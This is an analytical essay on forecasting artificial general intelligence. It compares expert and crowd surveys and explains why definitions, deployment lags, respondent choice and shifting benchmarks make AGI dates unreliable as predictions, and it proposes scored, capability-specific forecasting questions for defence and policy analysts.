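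The Metaculus dates are earliest partly because the tests are easier. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecasting website needs a resolution criterion somebody can check, which usually narrows the target. Passing all four tests for weakly general AI would not show that a system could run a project for a month. The criteria can also be too strict in irrelevant ways. For example, a model that could manage an army's entire supply chain would not meet them until somebody had tested it on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

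### Different people at different times

The definitions cannot explain every difference in the table. FRI's threshold excludes occupations that are mainly physical, while HLMI includes them, so FRI's should be easier to meet in that respect. Yet FRI's experts gave a later date than AI researchers did in 2023, even though the experts had seen two and a half more years of progress.

Forecast dates also depend a good deal on who is surveyed. Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment (2017)* notes that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who attend AGI conferences may well be inclined to think AGI is coming soon.

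A larger survey in 2017 followed up that question with other groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that AI researchers gave a median date of 2065 and roboticists gave 2061, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing program gave 2039. The two expert groups were judging whether a machine could match a typical person in most professions, which is an easier target than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. Their dates were still no earlier than the 2061 that AI Impacts had obtained for its harder target in 2016. In this case, the choice of respondents affected the forecast more than a large difference in definition did.

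Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar effect in their own data. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two mainstream AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. AI Impacts asked identically worded questions about HLMI and full automation in 2022 and again 14 months later, in 2023. The forecast date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys. For the 32 more specific tasks in both surveys, from folding laundry to writing a history essay, the average date moved only one year earlier. Researchers already expected AI to do most of those tasks fairly soon, so the dates had less room to move, but concrete descriptions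 may also make people's answers more stable.

Metaculus's median date for AGI has moved even further, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. They also describe a possible bias in the opposite direction, a tendency for forecasters in any period to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Their evidence is a small set of historical predictions. Some recent forecasts do fit the pattern. The dates for HLMI in 2023 and 2024 were 24 and 18 years away, and FRI's experts in 2026 were looking 24 years ahead. But the 2016 survey's date was 45 years away, so the pattern is only a reason to suspect a bias.

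### A researcher and an economist

Two people can agree on what AGI is and still give different dates if one is predicting when it will first exist and the other when it will be widely used or measurably change society. Sarma and colleagues draw this distinction and give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045.

Suppose AGI first exists in year *T*, companies take *a* years to deploy it widely, and its effects on employment take another *b* years to become large. The economist's date is then

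*E* = *T* + *a* + *b*

If *T* is 2030, both people are right as long as *a* + *b* is at least 15. Five years of deployment followed by ten years of reorganisation would be enough. If the delay matched electricity's two to four decades, the effect would arrive between 2050 and 2070, and even the economist's date would be too early. If software spreads easily enough that *a* + *b* is only five years, major effects would arrive in 2035, and the two forecasts could not both be right.

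So the researcher and the economist may not disagree about AGI. They should compare their estimates of the delay. If the researcher expects three years and the economist expects 20, they disagree about companies, regulators and workers, subjects on which the researcher has no special expertise.

The AI Impacts questions concern when a machine becomes feasible, which may be even earlier than Sarma and colleagues' first stage, because a laboratory might be able to build the machine years before it chose to. Reading 2047 as the year when half of all offices will be empty leaves out the decision to build, the deployment and the economic adjustment.

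Large effects could also come before AGI. FRI asks its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which runs from trivial inventions to events like the rise of humans. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century", above credit cards, which rank as a "technology of the decade". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that expectations had risen by spring 2026. The experts thus expect a very large social effect by 2040, ten years before their median date for AGI. Less capable systems could cause it, so if the panel's forecasts are right, an official who waited for AGI before preparing for social change would probably be late.

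### What remains when everyone uses the same definition

Better definitions would not make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

In 2025, FRI's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. The question leaves little room for confusion about the target, yet a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. If Alpöge and Claude's proof stands, the higher estimates will look more accurate.

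AI researchers seem to know that they disagree about the timing of HLMI. In the 2023 survey, 46% thought their view differed from the typical researcher's by "a moderate amount", and another 10% said "a lot".

Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether developers can reach AGI by enlarging and improving current systems or will need a different approach. Someone who thinks current methods are enough can estimate a date from trends in computing power. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 with her Biological Anchors model, which compares the computing power available to train AI with estimates based on the human brain. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Later analysts put newer figures for hardware and algorithms into similar models and got central estimates of around 2030. The faster trend moved the date by about 20 years, with no change to the target. Someone who thinks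 current methods will stall has no reason to accept either date, because on that view AGI requires a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict from a trend when that will come.

Discussion doesn't reliably close such gaps. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts spent months exchanging arguments about dangers to humanity, including AI. Sarma and colleagues report that the participants still disagreed substantially about AI risk at the end. They disagreed about danger and not only about dates, but after months of structured debate they can hardly have misunderstood each other.

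## Why is a category not a forecast, and what should be forecast instead?

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI still give very different dates for it, so the definition doesn't determine the date. People nevertheless use category names as if they were predictions. A commentary from LawAI, prompted by OpenAI's o3 model, urges the US Congress to "treat AGI as an inevitability" and argues that the remaining questions are when it will arrive and, more importantly, how to manage its arrival. No event could prove the claim of inevitability wrong, because it sets no date by which AGI must exist.

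### A name without a date

A forecast needs a date, a probability and a test of whether it came true. The term "AGI" provides none of these. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" can't provide even the test, because people differ in culture, education, stage of development and access to tools. Nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine the results, or how much time and computing power a machine may use. On this view, calling a machine "human-level" is a loose social comparison that doesn't specify what the machine can do.

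One reply is that a category doesn't have to be a forecast, and that many useful words have imprecise boundaries. "Great power" has no mathematical definition, yet historians can tell that Britain was one in 1900 and Belgium wasn't. Forecasters can also add tests and dates to a category themselves, as Metaculus and FRI do for AGI.

That reply rescues the word, but it doesn't rescue anyone who uses the word alone as a prediction. Adding the missing parts also makes it possible to score the forecast. A common method is the Brier score:

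*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The formula can score a forecast about a specific event, but not a claim like "AGI is inevitable". FRI's experts, for example, disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands and FRI credits it to AI, an expert who said 81% will score 0.04 and one who said 30% will score 0.49.

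### A list that looks like a timetable

In *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, an article for The Defence Horizon Journal, Gettel (2026) divides AI into "three main phases": large language models, AGI and superintelligence. He classes current language models as narrow AI and calls superintelligence the final stage. An officer reading this could easily conclude that AI must pass through these phases in order, and that the serious consequences will come only in the later ones.

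The engineer Eric Drexler described a different route in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his model, which he called "comprehensive AI services", developers keep building systems that each do a limited job, such as translating documents, designing circuits or testing software. Some of these services help to develop others, so the collection grows faster as more of that work is automated. Eventually it could cover nearly every task people want done, and do some far better than any person could, without anyone building a single general agent that pursues its own goals. Society could then change as much as it did in the industrial revolution, and an analyst who was watching only for AGI would miss the change.

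Since 2019, developers have mostly moved toward general-purpose models. One model now translates, writes software and does many of the other jobs that Drexler gave to separate services, and companies increasingly build agents on top of such models. His account therefore looks doubtful as a description of how AI is developing. But it still works as a counterexample to the idea that transforming society requires AGI, provided that narrow systems could transform it together.

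Jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's abilities across tasks, also upsets the order. The term comes from a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Sarma and colleagues describe. Consultants who used GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. Consultants and an enemy's planning staff therefore can't assume that a system good at one job will be good at the next.

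Some arithmetic shows why dangerous abilities needn't wait for general ones. Suppose AGI means matching human experts at each of *n* kinds of task, and AI reaches that level at task *i* in year *T*ᵢ. If later systems keep the abilities of earlier ones, AGI arrives in the year

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

If machines match experts at breaking into networks in 2027, at designing pathogens in 2030 and at running a company in 2041, AGI arrives in 2041. By this definition, every dangerous ability on the list must arrive by the time AGI does, and some may arrive many years earlier. Progress towards AGI is also hard to judge. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

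The list correctly places AGI before superintelligence, which by definition includes AGI's abilities and so can't arrive first. But we can't infer from the definitions how long the gap will be, or whether the consequences will come in the same order as the machines. The last missing ability could also matter more than the others. Gubrud argues that the great danger begins when a commander no longer needs a person for *any* step, and a commander whose machine handles four steps out of five still needs a person for the fifth.

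### Whether anything happens at the threshold

Even a perfectly defined threshold might not matter much. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could mistake the explosion, and the bomb affected the world at once. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. They argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give governments and businesses no reason to act differently.

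Part of their case is that AI, like electricity, will take decades to spread. They also distinguish a system's capability, or how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its power to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. For example, AI may never outperform medical researchers at their whole job, however capable it becomes, because society shouldn't and won't let it run large experiments on patients. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Whether a system meets that definition therefore depends on what people allow it to do as well as on its capability, so testing a model alone in a laboratory couldn't show that the definition had been met.

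The best reply is that automating AI research could be a threshold with sudden effects. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. The group's members also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a later article written with the other camp, they say they expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research. Their argument therefore doesn't require AGI itself to be a sudden break either.

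A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AI can do a share *f* of AI research instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

Automating half of research doubles its speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so outsiders might see little change for years and then a great deal at once. But if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, research will never go more than ten times as fast, even if machines do everything else. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the bottlenecks might be the cost of computing power, the need for data from people or the physical world, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas.

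The evidence on research automation is hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues report that experts at a July 2025 workshop broadly agreed that leading companies were already using AI to speed up their own research, but disagreed sharply about how far this could go. People inside the companies may also misjudge the speed-up. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the result is still a good reason to measure the speed-up instead of relying on people's estimates.

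Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement, that it might cause some sudden effects, and that early-warning systems are important. Their essay also leaves out military AI, so a defence analyst can't simply adopt its conclusion. If a model could break into networks, a cyber unit could use it long before businesses had reorganised around it. They make a good case that an announcement of AGI shouldn't set policy, but they haven't shown that no threshold matters. Strategists should directly forecast one that does, the share of AI research that machines can do.

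Some of this dispute may be about labels. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI advising company heads on most or all of their big decisions. The post questions whether such an AI could fall short of AGI, or something very close to it.

### Targets that move

A forecast also loses its value if people later change its target. AI has a long history of this. Once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. This is called the "AI effect", and a well-known summary of it is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess was a standard example of intelligent behaviour until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, after which critics put the win down to brute calculation. People likewise stopped regarding speech recognition and reading printed text as signs of intelligence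 once machines could do them.

Some of these revisions were reasonable. People once assumed that anything able to beat the world chess champion could also think about other things. Deep Blue disproved this, so it made sense to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. But it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a test was changed because it measured the wrong thing or just because a machine passed it.

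Money and politics can also make the definition of AGI looser or stricter. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* collects definitions that range from matching an average person to the reported test of $100 billion in profits. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare a coming system to be AGI, since part of their market value may rest on having promised it. Microsoft's old contract with OpenAI gave it an incentive to resist such a declaration.

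In an opinion piece for Asia Times, Jan Krikke argues that a national strategy built on such a target is unstable. He notes that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term". Krikke compares AI to an aeroplane, which flies without working like a bird, and regards the gap between machine and human intelligence as structural. For a strategist, though, the comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because an aeroplane can bomb a city however little it resembles a bird.

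Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, and the industry later based its planning on his observation. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't match that rate. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasts of AGI may work similarly by attracting money and talent. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If officials warn of an AI-enabled attack on the power grid and operators then strengthen the grid, the attack may never come, and the warning will seem mistaken.

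These problems are not unique to AGI. Predictions about inflation and elections also influence the people they are about, and economists still make them. Criteria that change over time are the more serious problem, but a simple remedy is to write down the test before anyone knows the result and have someone with no stake in the answer apply it.

### What a narrow scope leaves unsaid

A study that covers only narrow AI isn't predicting that other kinds of AI will be unimportant during the period it covers. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) shows how to limit a study openly. It sets AGI aside to concentrate on current and near-term systems, but it says AGI deserves the attention it receives and warns that progress towards AGI could speed up the benefits and risks the paper describes.

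Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the study concludes. A study can conclude that drone swarms will be hard to adopt without taking a view about AGI. But if it concludes that AI will give nobody a lasting military advantage before 2040, it has to take one, since AGI might provide such an advantage.

Suppose a study shows a 90% chance that nobody gains a lasting advantage if only narrow AI matters before 2040, and there is a 70% chance that only narrow AI will matter. The overall probability that nobody gains a lasting advantage is then at least 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. It could be as high as 93% if nobody would gain one in the other cases either, but the study doesn't cover those cases. Anyone who quotes the 90% without the condition is assuming that only narrow AI will matter, which the researchers never predicted. Horowitz explained why he left AGI out, so the main risk is that readers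 will repeat his conclusions without mentioning that limit.

The boundary between narrow and general AI can also move after a study is published. In December 2024, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* illustrated the narrowness of AI by noting that no single system could both write a child a new bedtime story every day and beat anyone at Go. Less than five months later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that a much more competent system with the same design as o3 would be superhuman at chess because it would download and run a chess program. A general-purpose model can acquire a narrow skill by using a narrow tool, so a study limited to "narrow AI" may cover less and less of what ordinary software can do.

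### Capabilities, conditions and scenarios

Analysts can avoid many of these problems by forecasting particular abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes this approach by selecting the capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm and defining threshold levels for them. The thresholds do not depend on whether a model is AGI. A defence ministry could likewise ask when AI will be able to find unknown flaws in the ministry's networks, or plan a month of supplies for a division.

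Questions about the next 6 to 24 months are especially useful because forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding tournaments on such questions and giving more weight to the forecasts of people who do well. They cite an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests such as competition mathematics. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. People who forecast well over two years may still misjudge the next twenty, but their record is better evidence of good judgement than their job title is.

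An official also needs to know what difference a decision would make. A forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening helps little if nobody knows whether a policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasts that depend on a choice. For example, forecasters might put the chance that China matches the best American model within six months at 60% if Washington keeps its export controls on AI chips, and at 70% if it lifts them. An official can then weigh the ten-point difference against the drawbacks of the controls.

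Half of each such pair can never be scored, because Washington will either keep the controls or lift them. The difference between the two forecasts may also reflect something other than the policy's effect. If forecasters expect Washington to lift the controls only after China has nearly caught up, they will give a higher figure for that case even if the controls achieve nothing.

Scenarios are useful when nobody trusts the probabilities. Armed forces prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would need a great deal of preparation. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating sudden progress in AI the same way. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic scenario can be used to justify almost any amount of spending, and that the research or useful products that heavy precautions prevent are hard to see. Scenarios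 are therefore better for identifying missing plans than for deciding how much to spend on each.

### Triggers for thinking again

A plan that assumes slow progress in AI should state what evidence would show that assumption to be wrong. For example, Sarma and colleagues say officials should reconsider their long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

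Analysts can estimate when they might need to reconsider. METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In December 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. A two-week project, about 80 working hours, is four doublings away. AI would reach that length in spring 2028 if the doubling time is seven months, METR's average since 2019, or in spring 2027 if it is four months. By May 2026 METR had put a newer model at 16 hours or more, which favours the earlier date. But METR also warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer, so confirming that AI has reached 80 hours will require a harder test.

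The trigger for research automation needs a clearer definition, because "half of AI research" could mean half of the hours, the experiments or the code. A model might write 90% of a laboratory's code while people still choose every experiment. Companies also hold most of the relevant data. Sarma and colleagues propose that laboratories record this data in standard formats so they could later share it securely with regulators.

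They also warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, without much change in policy. Officials argue about what such results mean, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could have specified in advance. A trigger should therefore require officials to meet and review the plan, but leave the decision to them.

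### "AGI will decide the balance of power by 2030"

A claim like this is imprecise, even though it contains a year. "AGI", "decide" and "balance of power" could each mean several things, and "by 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The claim also combines three predictions: that a very capable system will exist, that one side will have it well before the other, and that it will change who is stronger. Here is one way to separate them, taking the United States and China as the two sides.

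| Question | Deadline | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system be able to finish long projects alone? | 31 December 2029 | METR or a government testing institute reports that one system, with no human help, completed at least half of 20 new software projects that would each take a skilled programmer two weeks or more. |
| If an American or Chinese system passes, will the other country stay behind for a year? | 31 December 2030 | Twelve months after the first pass, the same tester has found no system from the other country that passes. If neither country passes by the end of 2029, the question is void. |
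| Will AI have decided which country has the military advantage? | 31 December 2030 | At least 10 of 15 military specialists, named in advance, judge that AI adopted after 2026 is the main reason why one country would have the advantage in a war over Taiwan. |

Suppose a forecaster gives the capability a 70% chance, a one-year lead a 30% chance if the capability appears, and a decisive military effect a 40% chance if both happen. The probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 8%. She can think very capable AI is likely by the end of 2029 and still consider the original claim unlikely.

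AI could decide the military balance without that chain, for example through cheap drones that both countries have but only one uses well. If she gives that a 10% chance in the remaining 79% of cases, it adds another 8 percentage points, for a total of about 16%. In this invented example, half of the chance that AI decides the balance comes from routes the original claim leaves out.

Separating the questions also shows where people disagree. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to spread quickly between countries, so they would presumably think a one-year lead unlikely. In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will still be able to destroy each other after AGI. He might accept that one country could get far ahead in AI but doubt that its lead would settle much between nuclear powers.

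### What precise questions leave out

The three questions are easier to answer than the original claim partly because they cover less. Software projects are a poor measure of general ability, and a system could pass that test without being able to plan a campaign. The question about a lead depends on public results, so a secret Chinese or American model wouldn't count. The panel's verdict would be an opinion, and its members might not know about the weapons that mattered most.

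The questions can also miss important events. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states may misjudge each other. If a mistaken belief that China was months from AGI led to a war in 2028, the capability question could still resolve "no". Three specific questions can make everything else seem irrelevant, especially once they have probabilities attached. A broad term like "AGI" at least encourages an analyst to consider capabilities, beliefs, accidents and economic growth together.

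Precise thresholds also go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that American export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could theoretically perform 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which the best models remained well below expert level. By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

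An old threshold can be worse than none if officials keep watching it after it has stopped being informative, and developers may train their models to do well on any test that governments care about. Analysts can reduce both problems by keeping some test questions secret and regularly replacing the public ones. They can also ask the panel each year to name the most important development in AI that the current forecasting questions don't cover. Nobody can score the answers, but they would be a good source of questions for the following year.
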